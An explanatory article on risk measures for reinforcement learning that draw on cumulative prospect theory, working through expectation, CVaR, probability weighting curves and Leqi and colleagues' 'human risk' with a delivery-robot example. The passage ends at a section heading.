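# Risk measures for reinforcement learning built from how people perceive outcomes

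## What is a risk measure, and how can human perception enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The outcomes of its actions depend partly on chance, so the agent needs a way to compare risky options with safe ones. A risk measure is a rule that turns each option's distribution of outcomes into one number, and the option with the better number ranks higher.

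The usual risk measure is the average outcome. People often rank gambles differently, and some researchers have built agents whose risk measure imitates how people rank them. Most of that work draws on cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model of how people choose between gambles that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992).

### A robot with two routes

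Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a campus. Its designers give it a reward of 20 for delivering the parcel and take away 1 for every minute on the way. A fast route through a crowded square takes 10 minutes, and a slow route behind the buildings takes 13. Nothing ever goes wrong on the slow route. On the fast route the robot hits a pedestrian in one run out of a hundred, and for that the designers take away another 200. (These are made-up figures, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

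The robot's return is the sum of the rewards it collects in one run. The return is 7 on the slow route. On the fast route it is 10, or −190 if there is a collision. In tasks that go on indefinitely, designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up, but a single delivery needs no discount.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. The policy "always take the fast route" gives a return of 10 with 99% probability and −190 with 1% probability. These objective probabilities make up the policy's return distribution. A policy can also be stochastic, meaning that the agent chooses at random with set probabilities. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the routes gets 10 in 49.5% of runs, 7 in 50% and −190 in 0.5%.

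Prashanth and Fu (2018), in their survey *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classic objective as finding the policy with the lowest expected cost, where a cost is a reward with its sign flipped. They add that the learning algorithm often has only samples to work from. It then has to estimate the 1% chance of a collision from runs, and a robot that has crossed the square a hundred times has a better than one in three chance of never having hit anyone.

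### Expectation, expected utility and CVaR

Expectation is the average return over many runs. For the fast route it is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−190) = 8, against 7 for the slow one. An agent that maximizes expectation therefore learns to take the fast route across the square, because the three minutes saved on most trips outweigh the loss on the occasional trip when it encounters a pedestrian.

With expected utility, the designer first converts each return into a utility, a number for how good or bad that return is, and then averages the utilities with the true probabilities. If the returns of 7 and 10 keep their face value but a collision counts double, at −380, the fast route scores 9.9 − 3.8 = 6.1, below the slow route's 7. Prashanth and Fu describe a much-studied version, exponential utility, in which one parameter β sets the degree of caution. Rewritten for returns instead of costs, the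 score of a policy is −(1/β) log E[exp(−β × return)], where E stands for the average. The fast route scores about 7.8 with β at 0.001, still above the slow route's 7, but only about 3.8 with β at 0.01. For small β the score is roughly the average return minus β/2 times the variance, so it approaches the plain expectation as β goes to zero.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the worst 5% of runs on the fast route, one run in five is a collision and the others are ordinary, so the CVaR is 0.2 × (−190) + 0.8 × 10 = −30. The slow route still scores 7. The ranking depends on the chosen fraction, though, and the fast route scores higher again once that fraction exceeds two thirds.

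| Risk measure | Fast route | Slow route | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 8 | 7 | fast |
| Expected utility, collision counted double | 6.1 | 7 | slow |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −30 | 7 | slow |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 7.5 | 7 | fast |

The slow route scores better under both expected utility and 5% CVaR, but for different reasons. Expected utility changes the value of a collision and leaves its probability at 1%. CVaR drops the best 95% of runs from the calculation, which in effect raises the collision's share from 1% to 20% while its value stays at −190.

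*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2022) defines a risk measure as a map from random variables to real numbers. A risk measure is "coherent" if it meets four conditions, stated here for costs. A cost that is never higher than another must not get a higher score. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome must add that amount to the score, and doubling every outcome must double the score. The score of two costs together must not exceed the sum of their separate scores. CVaR is coherent, but CPT is not. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) states that CPT usually breaks the conditions on adding a fixed amount and on combining two costs.

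All the measures in the table are also law-invariant, which means they depend only on the distribution of returns, not on what produced them. A return of −190 counts the same whether it comes from hitting a pedestrian or from dropping the parcel in a pond.

### The three parts of cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman started from choices that people repeatedly make and that expected utility cannot explain. Expected utility is a weighted sum over outcomes, and they kept that form but changed both the values and the weights.

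One change is the reference point, the outcome level above which results count as gains and below which they count as losses. It was introduced to account for framing, the shift in people's preferences when an experimenter describes the same options as losses instead of gains. With a reference point of 0, the robot's slow route is a gain of 7. For a customer who expects a normal fast trip, the reference point may be 10, which makes the slow route a loss of 3. The theory doesn't specify where to put the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing to supply it.

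The outcome-value function maps a gain or loss to its subjective value. (Psychologists call it the "value function", but in reinforcement learning that term means the expected return from a state onwards.) The curve flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The steeper slope for losses reflects loss aversion. For example, people turn down even-odds bets unless the possible gain is about twice the possible loss. The flattening helps explain why people will gamble to escape a sure loss. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curves, a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of gaining $200. A sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, even though the gamble loses $128 on average.

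The probability weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights, which are how much each outcome counts in a choice. It inflates small probabilities of extreme outcomes and deflates moderate and high probabilities. Because the function applies to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of doing at least this badly, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others as well as on its own probability.

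The original prospect theory of 1979 transformed each probability separately. As a result, it could rank an option above a plainly better one, and it was hard to extend to options with many outcomes. If the slow route had a hundred slightly different travel times, each with a 1% chance, inflating every 1% separately would give the route far too much total weight. The cumulative version adds weight to the few best and worst times and reduces the weight of those in the middle.

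The value curve and the weights together produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People avoid risk for likely gains and seek it for likely losses, and both tendencies reverse when the probability is low. Accounts in the machine-learning literature sometimes omit this reversal. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* illustrates CPT with an example in which people choose a sure $500 over a 10% chance of $5,000, but prefer the gamble when the amounts are losses. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects tended to do the opposite at such odds, though for smaller stakes. At probabilities of 10% or less, 78% of their choices about gains were risk-seeking and 80% of their choices about losses were risk-averse. The reversal applies to the robot because a rare collision is a low-probability loss.

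Even there, the theory is less definite than its users tend to assume. Tversky and Kahneman warned that the weighting function is not well behaved near its endpoints, where people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it entirely. They endorsed their fitted curve for probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range that excludes the robot's 1%.

### The Allais choices

The best-known argument for weighting probabilities comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people choose the chance of $5 million.

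Each choice looks sensible by itself, but no utility function allows both. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million means that

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). Taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

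and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves the same inequality pointing the other way. However much or little a person cares about money, the two cannot both hold.

The conflict goes away if people do not weight probabilities in proportion to their size. Going from a 99% chance of winning something to certainty adds one percentage point, and so does going from 10% to 11%. If the first increase carries more weight than the second, a person can consistently make both of the popular choices. A weighting function that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between allows this, but changing the shape of the utility curve alone does not.

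### Three meanings of "misperception"

Suppose a customer wants the robot to take the slow route, although the fast one has the higher average return. If we say she misperceives the risk, we could mean several things.

She may have a **false belief about the probability**. If she thinks the robot hits someone in 2% of runs, then the fast route's average return is 6 under that belief, and the slow route is the right choice. The same is true for any estimate above 1.5%. She should change her mind if she sees the robot's logs.

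She may know that the figure is 1% and still give the collision a **decision weight** above 1.5%. The logs would then make no difference, because they contain nothing new to her.

Or she may weight the collision by its actual 1% probability but have a **different valuation of the outcome itself**, assigning it, say, −300 where the designers assign −190. Any value below −290 would have the same effect. Calling this valuation distorted assumes that the designers' penalty was right, which is far from obvious when the outcome is an injured pedestrian.

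The same choice fits all three explanations, so an algorithm that learns from choices can easily pick the wrong one. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They generated preferences from artificial users and had two learners infer the underlying rewards, one assuming expected utility and the other CPT. When the users followed CPT, the expected-utility learner kept choosing worse actions than the CPT learner, even with more data. The researchers think it mistook the users' risk sensitivity for a difference in what they valued. When the users followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because CPT's extra parameters only made learning harder. No people took part, so the experiment shows that this confusion can happen but not how common it is in practice.

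CPT represents decision weights and valuations of outcomes, not false beliefs. In Tversky and Kahneman's main experiment, the computer displayed the probabilities in figures, for example a 25% chance to win $150 and a 75% chance to win $50, so the subjects did not have to estimate them. The same article also reports a version of the Allais choices without stated probabilities, in which 156 money managers chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. Of these managers, 53% made the combination of choices that expected utility rules out. They may well have held mistaken beliefs about the index, but such beliefs alone cannot explain the result, because the algebra above works for any probabilities, true or false, as long as a person applies the same ones to both choices.

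Much of the literature is worded more loosely. *KTO* (2024), a paper on training language models, takes its weights from the slope of a function that maps cumulative probabilities to "perceived" ones. *Planning under non-rational perception of uncertain spatial costs* (2019), a paper on robot path planning, presents CPT as a model of how a decision maker perceives a risky environment. The formulas describe how much weight an outcome gets in a choice, but the wording suggests that people get the odds wrong. Unless a study has separately asked people what they believe, it is safer to read "perceived" as referring to that weight.

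In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to imagine shopping in a grocery store during the COVID-19 pandemic and to choose between a short path past sick customers, a long safe path and one in between. The participants saw the chance of being coughed at as a percentage, which fixed their beliefs about that event at least. The researchers deliberately left the consequences of exposure vague, so each participant had to decide how bad a cough was. Differences in choice could therefore come from decision weights or from valuations, and the choices alone do not show which.

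Suresh and colleagues report that CPT matched the choices better than expected risk or CVaR, but that comparison deserves little weight. They scored each model by how far people's choices deviated from its predictions, and they defined CPT's deviation as the smallest of three numbers, two of which already made up the score for CVaR, so CPT could not have come out worse.

### Where the transformation starts

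Most perception-based risk measures start from the objective distribution and then transform it. In *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, Liu Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019) do this for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They reweight the distribution of the model's losses with a probability weighting function and average the result, without using a reference point or an outcome-value function. Full cumulative prospect theory (CPT) also transforms the outcomes with a value function, but its input probabilities are still objective. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) compares expected utility and CPT on the same lottery, and presents expected utility as the case where every decision weight equals the outcome's probability.

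The robot therefore needs an estimate of the 1% chance of a collision before a weighting function can inflate it. A decision weight of 5% on the collision would lower the fast route's score from 8 to 0. But a robot that has had no collision in its first hundred trips may estimate the chance at zero. Weighting functions of this kind leave zero at zero, so the robot would still cross the square even with the most human-like risk measure.

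A customer's false belief would have to enter at the same early point, as a distribution that replaces the objective one. If she thinks the chance is 2%, the designer needs a second model of the square, based on her belief, and has to decide which model to use in the formula.

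## How is a model of perception turned into a formula for risk?

A designer can turn a chosen distribution of outcomes into a perceived risk with a few lines of arithmetic. The simplest version changes the weights of the outcomes but not their values.

### From probabilities to decision weights

Suppose the delivery robot arrives on time in 10% of runs, 5 minutes late in 80% and 30 minutes late in 10% (these figures are also invented). Lateness is a loss, so a higher score is worse. The average lateness is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7 minutes.

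To reweight this average, the designer lists the outcomes from worst to best and calculates, for each one, the chance of a result at least that bad. She then applies the probability weighting function w to these cumulative chances. An outcome's decision weight is the increase in the weighted chance from the previous outcome to this one, starting from zero. The table uses the curve w(p) = 2.8p³ − 4.2p² + 2.4p, whose origin is explained later.

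| Minutes late | Probability | Chance of being at least this late | w of that chance | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2008 | 0.2008 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.7992 | 0.5984 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.2008 |

Averaging the lateness with these weights gives 0.5984 × 5 + 0.2008 × 30, or about 9.0 minutes. The best and worst outcomes each get a weight of about twice their probability, and the ordinary one gets about three quarters of its probability. The weights still add up to one because w runs from 0 to 1 and the table divides that range among the outcomes. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (2001) starts from the same general form, a sum of utilities, each multiplied by a decision weight, where the weights are never negative and add up to one.

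The same total comes out if the designer counts minute by minute. Each of the first 5 minutes of lateness occurs with a 90% chance, which w turns into 0.7992. Each of the next 25 occurs with a 10% chance, which becomes 0.2008. Then 5 × 0.7992 + 25 × 0.2008 is again 9.0. For any loss L that is never negative, the general formula is

risk(L) = ∫₀^∞ w(P(L > t)) dt,

where P(L > t) is the chance that the loss exceeds t. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, call a measure of this form a distorted risk functional. If w(p) = p, it is the ordinary average.

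### Why w acts on cumulative probabilities

Applying w to each outcome's own probability, as the original prospect theory did, can rank a plainly better option below a worse one. Suppose two routes are both on time in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, route A is 30 minutes late, while route B is 29 minutes late half the time and 28 minutes late the other half.

When w is applied to each probability separately, route A scores 0.2008 × 30 = 6.02. Each 5% chance on route B gets a weight of 0.10985, so route B scores 0.10985 × (29 + 28) = 6.26. Route B gets the higher risk score even though its delays are shorter, because w gives two 5% chances more total weight than one 10% chance.

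The cumulative method gives 0.10985 to the 29 minutes and the remaining 0.2008 − 0.10985 = 0.09095 to the 28 minutes. Route B then scores 5.73, below route A. The integral above shows why this always works. If, for every level of loss t, one option is no more likely than another to exceed t, and w is an increasing function, then no part of the first option's integral can be larger, so the whole integral can't be larger either. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

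Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, describes the first method as natural at first but questionable on reflection. Tversky and Kahneman credit the cumulative method for known probabilities to the economist John Quiggin, who proposed it in 1982. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, still give the same reason for preferring the cumulative method to the original prospect theory.

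The cumulative method also makes the standard formula imitate people a little less closely. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that people sometimes choose a dominated option when the comparison is hard to see, and that their new version could no longer explain this. Few designers would want a robot to copy that mistake.

### The weighting curves

Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

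and their median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They liked this form because it has a single parameter and does not force w(0.5) to equal 0.5.

Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, pointed out that the curve is not always increasing. It dips when γ is below about 0.28. With γ at 0.2, for example, a 1% chance gets a weight of 7.5% and a 10% chance gets only 5.8%, so the argument about dominance no longer holds. Most experiments have produced estimates of 0.3 or more, so the dip is mainly a problem for programs that fit γ automatically without a lower limit.

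Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another curve from axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

This curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, for every value of α. It overweights probabilities below that point and underweights those above it. The curve also switches from concave to convex there. According to Prelec, empirical estimates put the crossing at about one third.

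Both curves become infinitely steep at 0 and at 1, and Rieger and Wang proved that this can give a lottery with a finite average an infinite CPT value. For example, a prize that is always above 1 and exceeds any larger amount x with probability x^−1.2 has an average of 6. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, its CPT value is infinite because the weights of ever larger prizes shrink too slowly to offset the growth in their subjective value. The CPT value is finite for every lottery with a finite average only if the exponent of the outcome-value function is smaller than the exponent of the weighting function. That condition failed in five of the seven studies that Rieger and Wang tabulated. The problem cannot arise when outcomes have an upper and a lower limit, as the robot's do.

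As a remedy they proposed a polynomial with finite slopes everywhere. It takes a simple form when factored:

w(p) = p + [3(1 − b) / (a² − a + 1)] × p(p − a)(p − 1).

The last product is zero when the probability is 0, a or 1, so a is the probability at which the curve crosses the diagonal. The parameter b is the slope of the curve at its flattest point. When b = 1, the curve is the diagonal and the measure is the plain average. The lateness table uses the curve with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3.

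The finite slope limits how much extra weight a rare event can get. With a = 0.5, the slope at either end is 3 − 2b, so the weight of a rare extreme outcome never reaches three times its probability. With b = 0.3, the limit is 2.4. The robot's 1% chance of a collision then gets a weight of about 2.4%, which lowers the fast route's score from 8 to about 5.3. The robot therefore prefers the slow route, which has a return of 7.

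### Human risk and the two-model example

Liu and colleagues use the polynomial to define human risk. Their starting point is F(loss), the chance that the loss is at most a given size. For losses that vary continuously,

human risk = E[loss × w′(F(loss))],

where w′ is the slope of w. The slope takes over the role of the differences in the table, because the weight of a very thin slice of the distribution is its probability times the slope of w at that point. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 the slope is 8.4F² − 8.4F + 2.4. A loss in the middle of the distribution therefore counts at 0.3 of its probability, and the very best and very worst losses count at 2.4 times theirs.

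Human risk is a special case of rank-dependent utility, the family of models that combine a utility function with cumulative weighting. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024) places two older theories within this family. One is expected utility, which transforms only the outcomes. Human risk belongs with the other, the dual theory that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1987, which transforms only the probabilities.

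Liu and colleagues compare two machine-learning models to show how their measure differs from the average. Model 1 has a 5% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Model 2 always loses 5.01. Model 1 has the lower expected loss, at 5 against 5.01. With the polynomial at a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the human risk of Model 1 is 100 × w(0.05), or about 10.99. Model 2 has only one outcome, which takes all the weight, so its risk stays at 5.01 and it now ranks first. The averages are so close that almost any overweighting of the 5% chance would have reversed the ranking. The figure of 10.99 is more informative than the reversal, because it is the certain loss that the measure treats as equally bad as Model 1.

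The formula with w′ assumes continuous losses, but Model 1 has a lump of probability at 0 and another at 100. If a programmer applies the formula anyway, F is 1 at the highest loss of each model, and the slope of w there is 2.4. Model 1 then scores 0.05 × 100 × 2.4 = 12.00 and Model 2 scores 5.01 × 2.4 = 12.02, so Model 1 again ranks as better, wrongly, because the weights no longer add up to one. Whenever many losses are tied, the calculation has to use differences of w instead, as in the lateness table.

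### The direction of counting

Liu and colleagues apply w to the probability of a loss no larger than a given amount, while Tversky and Kahneman apply it to the probability of a loss at least that large. The weight on Model 1's loss of 100 is therefore 1 − w(0.95) under the first convention and w(0.05) under the second. These are equal only if the curve is symmetric about its midpoint. The next table shows Model 1's risk under both conventions, with α set to 0.65 for illustration.

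| Weighting curve | w applied to the chance of exceeding a loss | w applied to the chance of staying at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Polynomial, a = 1/3, b = 0.3 | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| Tversky–Kahneman form, γ = 0.69 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| Prelec form, α = 0.65 | 13.0 | 13.5 |

Choosing a = 0.5 avoids the issue, but it puts the crossing point well above the one third that Prelec reports from experiments. If a designer moves the crossing point to one third, the convention changes Model 1's risk by half.

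For losses, the data support counting from the worst outcome. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, w(0.5) was below 0.5 on the estimated loss curves of all 25 subjects, so the worse half of a gamble over losses got less than half the weight. On the median curve, the worse half gets a weight of 0.45, whereas applying the same curve from the best outcome would give it 0.55. Even specialists mix the conventions. Rieger and Wang present a discrete formula that counts gains from the best outcome down as a special case of an integral that applies w to the chance of staying below each gain.

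Liu and colleagues also built a symmetric curve from information theory, without using data about people. The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rare events have high surprisal. The curve weights each loss level by the average surprisal of two events, that the loss is at most this large and that it is larger. If F is the probability of the first event, the curve's slope is −½[ln F + ln(1 − F)], which is about 0.69 at F = ½ and grows without limit as F approaches 0 or 1. Model 1's risk under this curve is about 10.1. A designer can use this curve to give rare extremes more weight without claiming anything about how people perceive them.

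### The full CPT value

The full CPT value adds a reference point and an outcome-value function v. With outcomes x measured from the reference point, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates give

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The designer weights gains and losses separately, counting gains from the best outcome down and losses from the worst outcome up. Written as integrals,

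CPT value = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(v(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(−v(X) > z)) dz,

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. This is a score for how good an option is, so higher is better.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a die roll. If the number is even, the player receives that many dollars, and if it is odd, the player pays that many. The average result is a gain of 50 cents. They give the formula without calculating the result, but we can do so using their parameter estimates. The gains of 6, 4 and 2 get weights of 0.239, 0.097 and 0.085, and the losses of 5, 3 and 1 get 0.231, 0.119 and 0.105. The gains contribute 1.64 and the losses −3.08, so the CPT value is about −1.44 and the player should refuse the game.

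Without the loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the total would be +0.27, so probability weighting alone would not be enough to reject this game. The six weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1, which is normal for gambles with both gains and losses because each side has its own weighting function.

The outcome-value function also lowers the risk of Model 1. The function flattens for large losses, so a loss of 100 is less than twenty times as bad as a loss of 5. The certain loss as bad as Model 1 is 100 × 0.1114^(1/0.88), or about 8.3, compared with 11.1 when the same weighting curve is used alone.

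Tversky and Kahneman's subjects evaluated this gamble, a 5% chance of losing $100. The median subject considered it equivalent to a sure loss of $8, and the full model fits that answer well. Human risk gives a higher figure, 10.99, with b set to 0.3. Liu and colleagues used that setting in some of their experiments to approximate Tversky and Kahneman's curve for high losses. But that curve was estimated together with an outcome-value function, and using it without one exaggerates the risk. If losses stay at face value, a weight of 8% reproduces the $8 answer, and the symmetric polynomial gives that weight when b is about 0.65. One median from 25 graduate students is not enough to set b, but it suggests that b needs a separate estimate for human risk.

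### Rare disasters and rare windfalls

Human risk can distinguish between options that have the same mean and variance. Liu and colleagues show this with a family of two-outcome losses. The loss is 1 − √((1 − θ)/θ) with probability θ, and 1 + √(θ/(1 − θ)) otherwise. The mean and variance are both 1 for every θ, but the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, changes with θ.

At θ = 0.9, the loss is 0.667 with 90% probability and 4 with 10% probability. The usual polynomial gives the rare loss a weight of 0.2008, so the human risk is 0.7992 × 0.667 + 0.2008 × 4, or about 1.34. At θ = 0.1, the rare outcome is a gain. The loss is −2 with 10% probability and 1.333 with 90% probability, so the human risk is about 0.66.

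Liu and colleagues prove that this holds in general when a = 0.5. Human risk is above the average loss when the rare outcome is bad and below it when the rare outcome is good, and the gap widens as b falls. Substituting the polynomial into the weighted average gives the result in one line:

human risk = 1 + 4(1 − b)(θ − ½)√(θ(1 − θ)).

On the same line, the bad outcome becomes rarer and larger as θ approaches 1, and the skewness grows without limit. Human risk, with b = 0.3, instead peaks at 1.35 when θ is about 0.85, then falls back towards 1. A one-in-a-thousand loss of 32.6 scores only 1.04, less than the one-in-ten loss of 4. This happens because the polynomial multiplies the weight of a rare loss by at most 2.4, and with the variance held at 1, the loss doesn't grow fast enough to make up for its falling probability. A designer who uses this measure to guard against very rare disasters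 will therefore get less protection than the phrase "overweights rare extremes" suggests.

CVaR over the worst 10% of cases is 4 for the first distribution and 1.333 for the second, which includes a rare windfall. CVaR ignores the other 90% of cases, so the windfall doesn't lower the score. A sure loss of 1 scores 1 under both measures, which makes it better than the distribution with the windfall under CVaR (1 against 1.333) but worse under human risk (1 against 0.66). CVaR suits someone who wants only caution, because human risk also reproduces the taste for long shots that makes people buy lottery tickets.

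### Which conditions of coherence survive

Human risk meets three of the four conditions for a coherent risk measure as long as w is an increasing function. A loss that is never higher cannot get a higher score (monotonicity), as the dominance argument already showed. Adding 10 to every loss adds 10 to the score (translation invariance), because the order of the losses stays the same and the weights add up to one. Doubling every loss doubles the score (positive homogeneity), because the order again stays the same.

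Human risk is not subadditive, meaning that two losses together can score more than the sum of their separate scores. Huang and colleagues report that a distorted risk measure is subadditive only if the curve it applies to the probability of exceeding a loss is concave. The slope of a concave curve never increases, so worse outcomes get at least as much weight relative to their probability as better ones. CVaR for the worst fraction k uses the concave curve min(p/k, 1), but a curve that gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes cannot be concave.

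For example, suppose two customers each claim 100 from the robot's operator on 70% of days, and their claim-free days never coincide. Each customer's claims have a human risk of 100 × w(0.7) = 58.2, which gives a sum of 116.5. But the operator pays 100 in total on 60% of days and 200 on 40%, so the human risk of the combined claims is 100 + 100 × w(0.4) = 146.7. An operator who assessed each customer separately and added the results would understate the total risk.

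| Condition | CVaR | Human risk | Full CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never-worse option never gets a worse score | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a fixed amount shifts the score by that amount | yes | yes | no |
| Doubling the outcomes doubles the score | yes | yes | no |
| The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks | yes | no | no |

(The entries for human risk and CPT assume increasing weighting functions. Huang and colleagues also allow curves that decrease in places, and conclude that a CPT-type measure may then satisfy none of the usual conditions.)

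The reference point breaks translation invariance. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* attributes the loss of both this property and subadditivity to the nonlinear weighting function, but human risk has a nonlinear weighting function and is still translation invariant. A simplified case with only the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 shows the reference point's effect. An even chance of winning or losing $100 scores 50 − 112.5 = −62.5, while refusing scores 0. If $100 is added to every outcome, the choice is between an even chance of $200 or nothing and a sure $100. Both options now score 100, so the clear preference for refusing becomes indifference.

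People behave in much the same way. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what value of x would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning x as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median answer was $112. They then added $70 to each of the given amounts. Under a translation-invariant measure, x would also have risen by $70, to $182, but the median answer was $149. Human risk cannot reproduce this result because it has no reference point.

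The paper also lists the doubling condition among those that CPT keeps, but CPT keeps it only if the outcome-value function is a straight line on each side of the reference point. With an exponent of 0.88, doubling every outcome multiplies the CPT value by about 1.84 instead of 2. The ranking of options does not change, so this failure matters less in practice.

### What law-invariance leaves out

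If the reference point is a fixed number, all these measures are law-invariant, meaning that options with the same distribution of outcomes get the same score. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers only law-invariant measures because others may be impractical to estimate from data. Its method uses records of an older policy's behaviour to estimate the distribution of returns under a new policy. The designer can then calculate any number of law-invariant measures from that one estimate.

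The accuracy of the results depends on the slope of w. Suppose returns lie between 0 and D and the estimated cumulative probabilities are off by at most ε. The average return is then off by at most Dε, the measure based on the polynomial with a slope of at most 2.4 by at most 2.4Dε, and CVaR over the worst 5% by at most 20Dε. The Tversky–Kahneman and Prelec curves have infinite slopes at the ends, so no bound of this kind exists for them. The polynomial therefore has the advantage among the perception-based measures when data are scarce.

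Law-invariance excludes some things that people care about. Tversky and Kahneman cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions. They also cite evidence that people often prefer to bet on events in a field they know well, even when a matched chance event has a clearer probability. The general version of CPT can represent such preferences because it weights events directly rather than through their probabilities. A designer who replaces the event weights with a single curve w(p) loses this ability, so the robot's score will be the same whether its 1% comes from a million logged trips or from an engineer's guess.

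The restriction also means that the score doesn't depend on which losses occur together. A penalty of 100 when a fair coin lands heads has the same distribution as a penalty of 100 when it lands tails, so the two get the same score. But if the operator already has to pay 100 on heads, the first penalty raises the worst-case loss to 200, while the second makes the total loss 100 whichever way the coin lands. To capture this difference, the designer has to score the operator's combined losses.

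## Why did Leqi and colleagues propose minimizing human risk, and what did they find?

Machine-learning models usually learn by minimizing their average loss over the training examples. In 2019 Leqi and colleagues asked whether they could minimize human risk instead. They noted that people who rely on a model want more from it than good average performance (fairness is their main example), and that people don't judge risky options by their averages. A model trained with a risk measure closer to people's own might therefore have some of the other qualities they want, without a separate constraint for each.

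This last step is a conjecture. The experiments behind CPT show how people choose between gambles for themselves, whereas fairness concerns how a model's errors are spread across different people. Leqi and colleagues instead rely on the extra weight that human risk gives to rare large losses, which a small group that a model handles badly may well have. They acknowledged that the idea "might not seem natural at first glance" and called the connection with fairness surprising.

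The proposal is about supervised learning, so the model doesn't take a series of actions. Leqi and colleagues credit earlier researchers with bringing CPT into reinforcement learning and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Those researchers wanted agents whose long-term returns matched people's preferences. Leqi and colleagues set aside CPT's reference point and outcome-value function, and point out that supervised learning has only losses, so there are no gains to treat differently.

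### The training rule

At each training step, the program calculates the loss of every example under the current model and sorts the losses. An example's rank divided by the number of examples is an estimate of F, the share of losses no larger than its own. The slope of the weighting function at F becomes the example's weight. The program then adjusts the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ − η Σ w′(F(lossᵢ)) ∇lossᵢ,

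where η sets the size of the step and ∇lossᵢ, the gradient, is the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest.

With ten examples and the usual polynomial (a = 0.5, b = 0.3), the weights from the lowest loss to the highest are 1.64, 1.06, 0.64, 0.38, 0.30, 0.38, 0.64, 1.06, 1.64 and 2.40. In ordinary training, every weight is 1. The extra weight on the best-fitted examples has less effect than it seems to. With squared error, for instance, the gradient is proportional to the error, so an example the model fits almost perfectly hardly changes the parameters, whatever its weight. Most of the difference from ordinary training comes from the extra weight on the worst-fitted examples and the reduced weight on those in the middle.

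Leqi and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. It treats the weights as fixed during each step, although a change in the parameters can reorder the losses and so change their weights. Human risk fell during training in their experiments, but they left finding a provably optimal algorithm as an open problem. One obstacle is that the weights first fall and then rise with rank. For example, if a measure puts all its weight on the smaller of two losses, a model can score well by fitting either example and ignoring the other. This creates two minima, and an algorithm that reduces the measure step by step may stop at the worse one.

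The weighting curve built from surprisal gives the rule a second interpretation, in which an example counts for more if its loss is surprising under the current model. Leqi and colleagues note that the polynomial with a = 0.5 and b = ln 2 (about 0.69) approximates this curve. The two agree in the middle of the range but not near its ends. For the model that loses 100 with a 5% chance, the polynomial gives a human risk of 7.6, against 10.1 for the surprisal curve. Leqi and colleagues also warn that surprisal weighting can make the distribution of losses heavy-tailed, which would make the risk hard to estimate from a sample. Surprising examples are also not always instructive, since a mislabelled photograph produces a large loss too.

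### A regression with a 5% minority

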